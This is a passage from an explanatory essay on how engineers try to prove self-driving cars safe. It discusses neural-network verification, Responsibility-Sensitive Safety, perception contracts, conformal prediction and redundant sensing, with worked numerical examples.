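A standard way to verify a system whose environment isn't fully known is to model an environment that can do everything the real one can and more. If a property holds in that model, it also holds in reality. Seshia and colleagues argue that this works for device drivers and similar software but not for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a very permissive model produces too many spurious counterexamples to be useful.

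For example, suppose the model allows anyone on the pavement to run into the road at 3 m/s at any moment. A car at 35 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds to stop, during which the person can cover more than 6 metres. The verifier would find a possible collision on almost any street with people on the pavement, and only a car that crawled would pass. If the engineers instead assume that people stay on the pavement, the proof succeeds but leaves out the most important case, a person running into the road.

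Seshia and colleagues propose proving safety under stated assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives. For example, if the proof assumes that nobody nearby moves faster than 3 m/s, the car can measure speeds and slow down when someone exceeds that limit. They say their early work extracted such assumptions automatically in simple cases. The method is sensible for speeds, distances and road conditions. It does not help much with the assumption that perception has detected everyone nearby, because the car can't use its list of detected people to find out who is missing from it.

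Some proofs simply take a limit on perception error as given. Peper and colleagues instead measure how often perception is wrong and then check whether the measurements still apply somewhere new. Their method has three steps:

1. They record runs in one environment and use them to estimate a range for each error probability. The data might show, for instance, that perception misplaces an obstacle between 2% and 4% of the time.
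2. A program called a model checker calculates the highest chance, β, that the system violates its specification if every error probability lies within its range.
3. They record runs in a new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error probabilities there also lie within the ranges.

The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets its specification in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If γ is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs meet the specification. When the new environment differs from the old one, the stated confidence falls, whereas an ordinary proof would stop applying with no indication that it had.

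This approach best answers the objection that nobody can model the whole environment, because it needs to model only how the environment affects perception. But Peper and colleagues tested it on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill, which are far simpler than driving on a street. Their model also draws new environmental conditions at each time step, so it does not naturally represent a shadow or an odd-looking object that causes the same mistake for several seconds. One unsafe run in 100 would also be far too many for a taxi. To support a much smaller β, engineers would need recordings of rare situations, which they are least likely to have.

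### Analysing the network

A neural network calculates its output in layers. In a common design, each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero:

*V*_i = ReLU(*W*_i *V*_(i−1) + *B*_i), where ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Each ReLU node either passes its value on or outputs zero. A network with *n* of these nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations of the two states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally take this to mean that no method can be fast in every case.

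But the worst case isn't typical. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids splitting most nodes into separate cases. They used it on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU nodes. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. In the 2026 contest, the best programs settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

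The aircraft networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so a specification can cover a whole range of situations. For images, researchers usually settle for a weaker property called local robustness: for every input within a small distance of a given image, the label does not change. If the image is *x* and its label is *c*, the property is

for every *x*′ with |*x*′_i − *x*_i| ≤ ε at every *i*: score_c(*x*′) > score_j(*x*′) for every other label *j*.

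Here *x*_i is one brightness value in the image. A typical ε is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital picture.

A verifier can't try every altered image, so it calculates bounds on each layer's outputs in turn. Suppose a toy network's input is one pixel, whose brightness *x* is 0.5 and may vary by 0.1 in either direction. One node calculates *a* = max(0, 2*x* − 0.7) and another calculates *b* = max(0, 2*x* − 1). The label is "pedestrian" if *a* − *b* is positive. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, *a* lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and *b* between 0 and 0.2, so *a* − *b* lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Because the lower bound is negative, these bounds don't prove that the label is stable.

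The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *a*, at *x* = 0.4, with the highest *b*, at *x* = 0.6. The verifier can split the range at 0.5 and bound each half separately. In the lower half, *a* is at least 0.1 and *b* is zero. In the upper half, *a* is at least 0.3 and *b* is at most 0.2. In both halves *a* − *b* is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. The best programs combine this splitting, known as branch and bound, with more precise bounds that account for how values depend on one another.

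The table gives results for the contest's winning program, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone no longer prevents verification, although some of those 18 properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The type of network matters more. Many recent driving models use transformers and can have billions of parameters, but the transformers in the contest had only two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. A lower-ranked program reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, and the contest accepts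 such proofs unless a rival finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also describe a simplified object detector that works on images 52 pixels square. For 66 of 72 questions, α,β-CROWN proved that the detector would still find the object after any allowed change.

High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. The most accurate of the three traffic-sign networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 robustness properties it checked across the networks. For 36 of them, it found an altered image that changed the network's answer.

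Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one network trained to withstand changes of up to two brightness levels classified 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under such changes. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to eight levels classified only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could verify 35.5%.

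Verifiers may well improve quickly. Two researchers used an AI coding agent to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it settled almost as many questions as the winner. Faster verifiers would further weaken the argument from size, but people would still have to specify a property worth proving.

### What a proof about one image leaves open

A robustness proof covers far more images than anyone could test. VGG-16 takes 150,528 brightness values as input. If each may go up or down by one level, the number of possible images has nearly 72,000 digits, though they all look the same to a person.

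A typical proof covers changes of only one or two brightness levels per pixel, but real images vary much more. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with a brightness of 30 out of 255, stands in front of a pale wall with a brightness of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 170 levels. Rain, glare and a turn of the head also change many pixels by large amounts.

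Researchers can replace the limit on pixel changes with a limit on physical movement, but so far the movements are tiny. MetaRoom, one of the contest's tests, checks whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. A car at 35 mph travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. The best programs proved 93 of 100 such recognition properties.

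Each proof also covers only one test image and the images that match it within ε at every pixel. A camera taking ten frames a second produces 36,000 new images an hour. Current programs are too slow to verify each frame as it arrives. The contest allowed up to 100 seconds for each question about the small transformers, but a car has only a tenth of a second between frames.

Even if a proof could be computed instantly, it would show only that the network's label is stable. If a network labels a woman with a bicycle "other", a verifier may be able to prove that the network gives the same wrong label to every nearby image.

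A useful network also cannot be locally robust at every image, because its label must change somewhere between the earlier picture of an empty road and the one of the same road with a child in it. Ideally, the label would change only at images where people disagree about what is there. Stating that condition exactly would again require defining "pedestrian" in pixels.

### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

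Since proofs about perception cover so little, developers rely heavily on measured accuracy. But accuracy counts all errors equally, even though their effects on the road are very different.

A confusion matrix shows how often each true situation led to each output. The table gives confusion matrices for two imaginary detectors that faced the same 1,000 encounters.

| In the car's path | Detector A: person | Detector A: nobody | Detector B: person | Detector B: nobody |
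|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person (100 encounters) | 98 | 2 | 82 | 18 |
| Nobody (900 encounters) | 18 | 882 | 2 | 898 |

Both detectors make 20 errors, so both are 98% accurate. Suppose that half of missed detections end with the car hitting the person, and that one needless braking in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision. A car with detector A would have about 1.02 collisions in these encounters, and a car with detector B about 9.00.

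The full matrix is more informative than a single accuracy figure, but it can also mislead, because the harm an error does depends on the distance and the planner. At 35 mph, missing someone for half a second is usually harmless if they are 80 metres away, but not if they are 15 metres away. Confusing a pedestrian with a bicycle does little harm if the planner uses the object's measured movement regardless of its label, but it mattered a great deal in Tempe.

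A count of a detector's errors doesn't show when they occur, which can affect whether the car responds to a person. Suppose a car approaches 100 people, each in view for 50 frames, and its detector misses a person in 100 of those 5,000 frames, so it is right in 98% of them. If it misses each person once, tracking can fill in the missing frames and the car can respond to everyone. But if the 100 misses cover every frame of two people, the car never detects those two.

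## Safety proofs that assume a limit on perception error

Nobody can yet prove that a car's perception is correct. But the planner and the brakes follow known equations, so engineers can try to prove that the rest of the car is safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated limit. They then have to find out whether the errors stay within that limit on real roads.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

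The best-known proof of this kind comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a collision, since no car can be guaranteed to avoid every collision. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy freeway has no escape if the cars beside it swerve into it, and it could avoid that risk only by not driving.

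RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a collision whenever you can do so without causing another.

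The rule about the vehicle ahead gives a minimum following distance:

*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½ *a* ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_r) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f)

The terms are:

- *v*_r and *v*_f, the speeds of the rear car (the self-driving one) and the front car;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b*_r, the least braking the rear car will then apply;
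- *b*_f, the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the rear car can also use that space. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The self-driving car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it could accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s². Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

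Suppose perception reports 20 m/s for the car in front when its true speed is 18. At the true speed, the last part of the sum is about 20 metres instead of 25, so the required gap is about 45 metres instead of 40. If the self-driving car keeps only 40 and the car in front brakes as hard as it can, they collide at about 6 m/s (14 mph). The safety check doesn't detect the error, because the measured gap satisfies the formula the whole time, and the log would record a sufficient gap.

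When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap and cannot hit the car in front unless the gap first shrinks below *d*. When the gap reaches *d*, there is by definition just enough room for the required braking. After braking, the rear car has stopped or the gap is safe again, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. In heavy traffic, the car works out the response required for each nearby vehicle separately and follows the strictest one.

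Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula misses some collisions that happen before the cars stop, because it compares only where they come to rest. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported their work. If a car at 30 m/s brakes at 9 m/s², with no response time, behind a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², both stop in 50 metres and the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car needs a gap of 10 metres, because it is faster than the front car for the first two seconds. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the front car could brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues added an equation to cover it.

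Such gaps are a good reason to have a computer check the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restated RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The mathematics is therefore sound, and the serious objections are to its assumptions.

### What the guarantee depends on

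Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user follows the RSS rules, there are no collisions. For a single car among ordinary drivers, they prove only that it will never be to blame, as RSS defines blame, while the assumptions hold.

A car can kill someone without being to blame. In one example, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must stop if it has room. If it doesn't have room, it hits the pedestrian but is not responsible. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres short of someone standing in the road.

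In the roadside scene, RSS would let the car hold 35 mph past a person standing on the pavement if cars have priority on that road. The braking threshold, which compares expected harms, would have the car slow down, because a 0.12 chance of someone crossing matters regardless of who would be to blame. The five RSS rules also cover only collisions, so a car could pass a school bus's stop arm, or drive between the cones of an empty closed lane, without breaking any of them.

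The proof also depends on the values used in the formula. A car cannot determine how hard the vehicle in front can brake, and if that vehicle brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies. The safest assumption is that the vehicle in front could stop instantly, but in the example this raises the following distance from 40 metres to 65. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and that regulators should set reasonable values.

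No single set of values suits all roads. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of their results for a front car that might brake at up to 9.8 m/s².

| Braking the self-driving car can count on | Minimum following distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s², as on ice | 695 m |
| 2.9 m/s² | 100 m |
| 5.9 m/s² | 41 m |
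| 9.8 m/s² | 17 m |

A car that always kept a distance of 695 metres would be useless on a summer day, but 41 metres would be dangerous on ice. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a separate distance for each. All the uncertainty is then about whether the car has selected the right domain. They anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty, and argue that it is easier to work with in this form. The car can take hints into account, for example by switching to a more cautious domain when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow it.

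That is a fair reply, but selecting a domain is also a discrete decision based on graded evidence. If the car selects "dry" and its tyres meet ice, the proof for dry roads no longer applies. The car in front may also have braked on cleared road while the self-driving car, slightly to one side, is on the ice.

RSS also needs assumptions about hidden road users. A car that allowed for a vehicle coming at any speed from behind a building could never turn out of a side street, so RSS lets it assume that hidden vehicles stay below some speed. It can also assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash out. Engineers can choose more cautious assumptions for some places, such as the street outside a school, but the proof does not determine what those assumptions should be. Sometimes nobody is clearly to blame for a collision. For example, a self-driving car that kept its proper distance may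 still hit a stationary vehicle that comes into view only when the car in front swerves at the last moment.

To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object. They calculated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one fatality per billion hours. Independence greatly reduces the amount of driving needed, because two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But darkness or heavy rain may affect both subsystems at once. Joint failures would then be much more common, and 100,000 hours might be too few to measure their rate.

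### From RSS to an industry standard

Because so much depends on these assumptions, the industry set out to standardise them through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, and by June 2022 Waymo's Francesca Favaro was acting chair, according to a status report from IEEE (2022). The plan in an earlier report from IEEE (2020) included defining an example model that conformed to the standard.

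IEEE (2022) published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, that April. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not make RSS compulsory, and its worked examples and methods for checking a model are for information only. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to find suitable values, and IEEE approved an amendment to IEEE 2846 in 2025.

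According to the IEEE 2846 working group's web page (*WG*), the standard does not cover perception or prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Agreement on the assumptions is useful, because developers can no longer leave out the possibility that the car in front brakes hard. But a car could comply with the standard and still be wrong by 2 m/s about the speed of the car in front.

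### Perception contracts

Engineers can allow for such errors in the proof. In the following-distance example, suppose perception never misreads the front car's speed by more than 2 m/s or its distance by more than 1 metre. If the measured speed is 20 m/s, the true speed could be as low as 18 m/s, which requires a gap of 45 metres, plus another metre to cover the distance error. A car that keeps a measured gap of just over 46 metres is therefore safe for every combination of errors within those limits, provided the other assumptions hold.

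Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an unreliable speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. In the definition given by Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a contract *M* lists, for every true state *x* of the car and its surroundings, the readings that perception may return. It must meet two conditions:

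- **Correctness.** For every safe state *x* and every reading *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state, *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)), is also safe. Here *g* is the controller, which turns the reading into steering and braking, and *f* describes how the car then moves.
- **Conformance.** For every safe state *x* and every environment *e* within a stated range, the actual reading, *h*(*x*, *e*), is in *M*(*x*). Here *h* is perception, and *e* includes things like fog and light.

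A "safe state" is one from which the car can remain safe, so a car travelling at 20 m/s a metre from a wall is not in one. Correctness involves only known equations, and the group has proved it for lane keeping and for landing a drone. Conformance involves the learned model, so the group tests it by comparing the model's readings with the true values in many conditions. If the readings stay within the contract on clear days but not in fog, the guarantee covers only clear days.

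Dividing the problem this way lets engineers work out from the safety requirement how accurate perception must be. If the lane-keeping proof holds for errors of up to 30 centimetres, they do not need to reduce the error to 5. They also do not need to analyse the network's internal calculations, which neural-network verification requires.

The car cannot use such a contract directly while driving, because it does not know the true state *x*. Miao and colleagues' software therefore works backwards from a reading to the states that could have produced it, picks the most dangerous, and drives as if that were the true one. With a reading of 20 m/s and an error of up to 2 m/s, it would assume 18 m/s. The team learned these sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

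Tests of the method ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle. One learned model detected the vehicle and another detected the lane lines. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. A run was unsafe if the car hit the vehicle or left its lane.

| Perception used | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
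| Perfect readings from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned perception | 9 |
| Learned perception with the correction | 42 |

In the scenarios where the correction prevented a failure, the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish, so the correction did not work by making the car drive very slowly. The 45 failures without the correction do not represent a typical failure rate, because the team deliberately chose severe weather for five of the six weather conditions.

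If perception conforms to the contract, a theorem guarantees that the car stays safe. The correction failed in 12 scenarios, and in all of them the team found states that violated the contract. On test data not used for learning, the contract held for 91.2% of readings. At ten readings a second, a failure rate of 8.8% would put nearly one reading a second outside the contract. Most such readings evidently did no harm, but with this many exceptions the theorem is weak evidence that a driverless taxi would be safe. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and one of the other two controllers was involved in none, so the choice of controller seems to have affected how much perception error the car could tolerate.

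### Interval Markov models

An error limit in metres or metres per second does not work for a missed detection, because there is no measurement to compare with the true value. It is more natural to ask how often the detector misses a vehicle at each distance and how those misses affect the chance of a collision.

Engineers can use a Markov model to calculate how likely a car is to crash when its detector sometimes misses obstacles. The model lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each one to each of the others, which depends only on the current state. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a state might be "30 to 35 metres away at 15 m/s". At each step, the detector either reports the obstacle, and the car may brake, or misses it, and the car carries on. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of a collision. In an interval Markov model,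 each transition probability is a range, because engineers can only estimate it from data.

Peper and colleagues, whose method the previous section described, used such ranges to check whether a guarantee carries over to a new environment. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, concentrate on making the ranges wide enough in the first place. Their method has three steps:

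1. Divide the distances into bins and count how often the detector found the obstacle in each. Suppose it did so in 900 of 1,000 images taken at 30 to 35 metres, or 90%.
2. Allow for chance in the sample. With 1,000 independent images, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%.
3. Allow for differences within the bin, since the detector probably does better at 30 metres than at 35. If a curve fitted to all the data changes by 5 percentage points across the bin, widen the range by 5 points at each end, to between 83% and 97%.

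With more bins, each interval needs a higher confidence level for all of them to be correct at once. With 40 bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.875% for each interval. Narrower bins reduce the widening in step 3 but leave fewer images in each bin, which widens the intervals in step 2.

If the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within each bin, then, with the chosen confidence, the true chance of avoiding a collision lies between the model checker's two values. Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in CARLA with automatic emergency braking and the YOLO11 detector. They fitted the model to 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a steady 6 m/s. They then ran 500 braking tests, each starting with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary car. The moving car crashed in 330 tests.

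The computed range contained the measured safety rate for every bin width tested. A simpler model, which treated the raw percentages from step 1 as exact, never did. Without step 3, the range contained the measured rate only when the bins were narrow.

This result supports the method but not the braking system, which crashed two times out of three. The method is useful because engineers could have learned from the model that the system was bad before running any braking tests. But an overconfident model could make them think a dangerous system was safe.

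The test was also favourable, because the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius in the same simulator that had supplied the images. Each approach produced about 360 images, which must have looked much alike, so the 181,000 images carry less information than 181,000 independent ones would. A standard confidence interval may therefore be too narrow. The model also gives the detector a new chance at every step, regardless of earlier misses, so it cannot represent a vehicle whose shape the detector misses every time.

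### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a limit on the next one. It requires no knowledge of how the errors are distributed or how the network works. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard rule. Engineers run perception on *N* examples that they held out of training, measure its error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a probability α that the next error will exceed the limit, the limit is the error in position

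*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose perception's errors in the front car's speed on nine held-out examples are, in m/s,

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0.

For α = 0.1, *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the limit is the ninth error, 2.0 m/s. The next error will be no larger than this with at least 90% probability. The following-distance example uses this limit, so a car that allows for it needs a gap of 45 metres. For α = 0.2, *k* is 8 and the limit falls to 1.4 m/s.

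If the new example comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The formal condition, called exchangeability, is that every order of the ten examples is equally probable.

Under the same rule, stronger guarantees need more data. With nine examples and α = 0.05, *k* is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth error, so the rule gives no limit. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples, and a guarantee that fails once in a million needs 999,999.

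Limits on perception error are harder to establish for driving because a car takes many readings. Suppose a manoeuvre lasts ten seconds with ten readings a second, and engineers want 95% confidence that all 100 errors stay within their limits. The simplest method allows each error a 0.05/100, or 0.0005, chance of exceeding its limit, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs and produces very loose limits. The effect of loose limits adds up over the manoeuvre, because the proof has to cover every position the car might have reached, and this set grows at each step.

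Geng and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the error limit depend on the car's state. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, but the error limit for high speed need not apply at low speed. Their program searches for the division of the car's possible states into regions that keeps the set of reachable positions smallest. They tested it on Mountain Car, a simple simulated task in which a camera-based controller drives a car up a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the sets of reachable positions were significantly smaller than with limits that varied only over time, at the same overall confidence.

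Conformal prediction also works for discrete outputs, where perception returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a "shield", which blocks any action that would be unsafe for at least one answer in the set. If a car's perception returned "pedestrian or postbox" for a shape at the roadside, the shield would allow only actions that are safe in both cases. This passes the uncertainty on to the planner, whereas picking a single label would discard it.

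Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft reached unsafe states less often than with a shield that trusted perception completely. But if the set of possible answers from perception is large, there may be no action that is safe for all of them. In that case they suggest handing control to a person, which a driverless taxi cannot do.

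Small risks also add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if perception were perfect, some action were always available, and every allowed action had a risk of at most λ, the risk over *n* steps would be at most 1 − (1 − λ)^*n*. With λ = 0.001, this bound reaches nearly 10% after 100 steps, which take ten seconds at ten decisions a second.

### When the dangerous case is unlike the data

The main objection to all these methods is that statistical limits on perception error hold on average over conditions like those in the sample, and the most dangerous situations may differ from those conditions.

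Even within the sample, a limit that holds overall can fail for most of one group of encounters. Suppose 950 encounters took place by day and 50 at night, and a 95% limit on perception error held in 940 of the daytime encounters and 10 of those at night. The guarantee is correct overall, since the limit held in 950 of 1,000 encounters, but perception error exceeded the limit in four out of five night-time encounters.

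Engineers can calculate a separate limit for night driving, much as Geng and colleagues do for different states and Koopman and colleagues do for different roads. This works well for conditions that engineers anticipate and can record often. But each condition needs its own data, and the rarest conditions have the least. The woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe might have counted as "pedestrian at night", along with many people who were much easier to recognise.

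A limit can also shift when the car moves to a new place. Peper and colleagues note that earlier perception contracts and probabilistic models offered no guarantee after such a change. In their tests, their method reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones. The method suits a company about to enter a new city, which can record some journeys there first. It helps little with a single strange event in a familiar city, because one event barely changes the overall error rates. A car could instead try to detect unfamiliar inputs as it drives, but that detector would make mistakes too.

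Another reply is that the proof is useful even if the limit sometimes fails. Whether the car is safe is hard to measure, but the proof lets engineers ask instead how often, and in what conditions, perception misreads the front car's speed by more than 2 m/s. They can also calculate how much an improvement in perception would help. In the following-distance example, halving the speed error from 2 m/s to 1 m/s shortens the required gap by a little over 2 metres.

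This is the best argument for the approach, but it works only if the limit covers the quantities that matter. In Tempe, the software mainly erred in forecasting where the woman would go, so a limit on position error alone might have held almost until the crash. An end-to-end network may never output the speed of the car in front, in which case engineers have no speed estimate whose error they can limit.

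## Independent checks, fallback manoeuvres and remote human help

Even an end-to-end network has to output a path, and a path is fairly easy to check. Engineers can therefore leave the network unverified and add a simpler program that tests each path before the car drives it and replaces any path that fails.

### A checker after the planner

*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a rule-based checker. The checker tests the planner's proposed path against a short list of rules, and the car follows a fallback path if the proposal fails. In simulation, most of the rejected paths left the drivable surface, ran into an obstacle or the predicted path of another road user, came too close to another vehicle, or needed steering too abrupt for a real car. Adding the checker reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. The main attraction of the design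 is that collisions stayed close to zero even when the learned planner was immature. However, the checker also made the car more timid, increasing passive behaviour by 29.5%.

The RSS following distance would be a good rule for such a checker because it needs only a few numbers. But as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out, RSS guards against planning errors only if perception is free of errors. A checker that used the same forecasts as Uber's software in Tempe would have approved the path on which the car hit the woman with the bicycle.

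The checker's own mistakes also affect safety. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident risk when the driving software, including its safety monitors, sometimes fails to respond to a hazard that perception has correctly detected. Raising that failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 affected safety far more than changing anything else in the model, which is a good reason to keep the checker simple enough to verify. However, the result depends on the model's low probability of perception failure, which nobody has been able to prove.

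### Two channels and their shared failures

A checker with its own sensors would not miss something just because the planner's sensors missed it. Many developers combine data from cameras, lidar and radar into a single picture of the surroundings. Mobileye instead uses two separate channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything relevant to driving.

Suppose each channel misses one hazard in 10,000, and the car brakes if either channel reports one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same hazard once in 100 million. But suppose 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. Those alone produce a joint miss in 0.01 × 1/10,000 of encounters, or one in a million, which is 100 times worse. In general, if *p* is the miss rate of each channel and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause,

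joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

At these values the first term is much larger than the second, so improving each channel tenfold improves the pair only about tenfold, not a hundredfold. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

Both channels can also miss the same hazard without a single cause blinding them both. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen at night, and each channel misses one hazard in 100,000 by day and 91 in 100,000 at night. The average is still one in 10,000. But even if the two channels' misses are independent of each other both by day and by night, both channels miss about eight hazards in 100 million, because most of each channel's misses happen at night.

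Braking when either of two independent channels reports a hazard makes misses rare but roughly doubles the false alarms. Braking only when both report one has the opposite effect. With three independent channels and a majority vote, a miss or a false alarm occurs only if at least two channels are wrong at the same time. If each channel is wrong one time in 10,000, that happens about three times in 100 million.

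A vote works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems that each estimate where a lane runs may give three different curves and no majority. In a set of slides for investors, Mobileye proposes an alternative with three parts:

- The primary system estimates where the lane runs.
- The guardian checks whether that estimate is valid.
- The fallback system makes its own estimate, which the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's.

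The car gets a wrong lane only if at least two of the three parts fail. Either the guardian approves a wrong answer from the primary, or it rejects the primary's answer, rightly or wrongly, when the fallback is wrong. If each part fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined failure rate is at most about 3ε². A majority vote gives the same bound, but here the guardian only has to judge an answer, not produce one. Like the two-channel calculation, this result depends on independence. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, adds that the logic for switching between redundant systems can fail in its own ways, and that research on the algorithms tends to neglect these failures.

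There is little public evidence on how often cameras, lidar and radar fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that their errors are probably roughly independent if engineers count misses and false alarms separately. That is plausible for the sensors themselves, since fog that blinds a camera affects radar much less. But the claim does not rest on measurements, and measuring how often the sensors fail together would be slow. A channel that misses one hazard in 10,000 would miss 100 in a million. If 1% of those misses had a cause shared with another channel, engineers would find about one such miss.

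The documented crashes are a reason to look for shared causes of failure beyond the sensors. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, and the mistake was in the software that used their data. A parked van hides a child from both a camera and a lidar. Two networks trained on recordings with few people pushing bicycles may misjudge the same person, even if one uses images and the other uses lidar points. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* presents separate models of the surroundings as a way to avoid the hundreds of millions of hours of data that validation would otherwise need. How much data these models save depends on β, which probably depends more on how similar the channels' software and training are than on the physics of light and radio waves.

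### Decisions that are safer than perception

A decision can also be more reliable than the individual detections behind it, even with a single set of sensors. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) proposes rewriting the conditions for risky manoeuvres so that a few mistaken detections do not change the decision.

Suppose a car must decide whether to swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid something flat on the road, such as a fallen sheet of metal. Its perception system divides the road ahead into 15 cells and reports which ones contain a flat obstacle. In each cell, it detects a real obstacle 85% of the time and reports a false one 20% of the time. If the car swerves whenever the system reports an obstacle in any cell, it will swerve on an empty road 96.5% of the time, because the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.8¹⁵.

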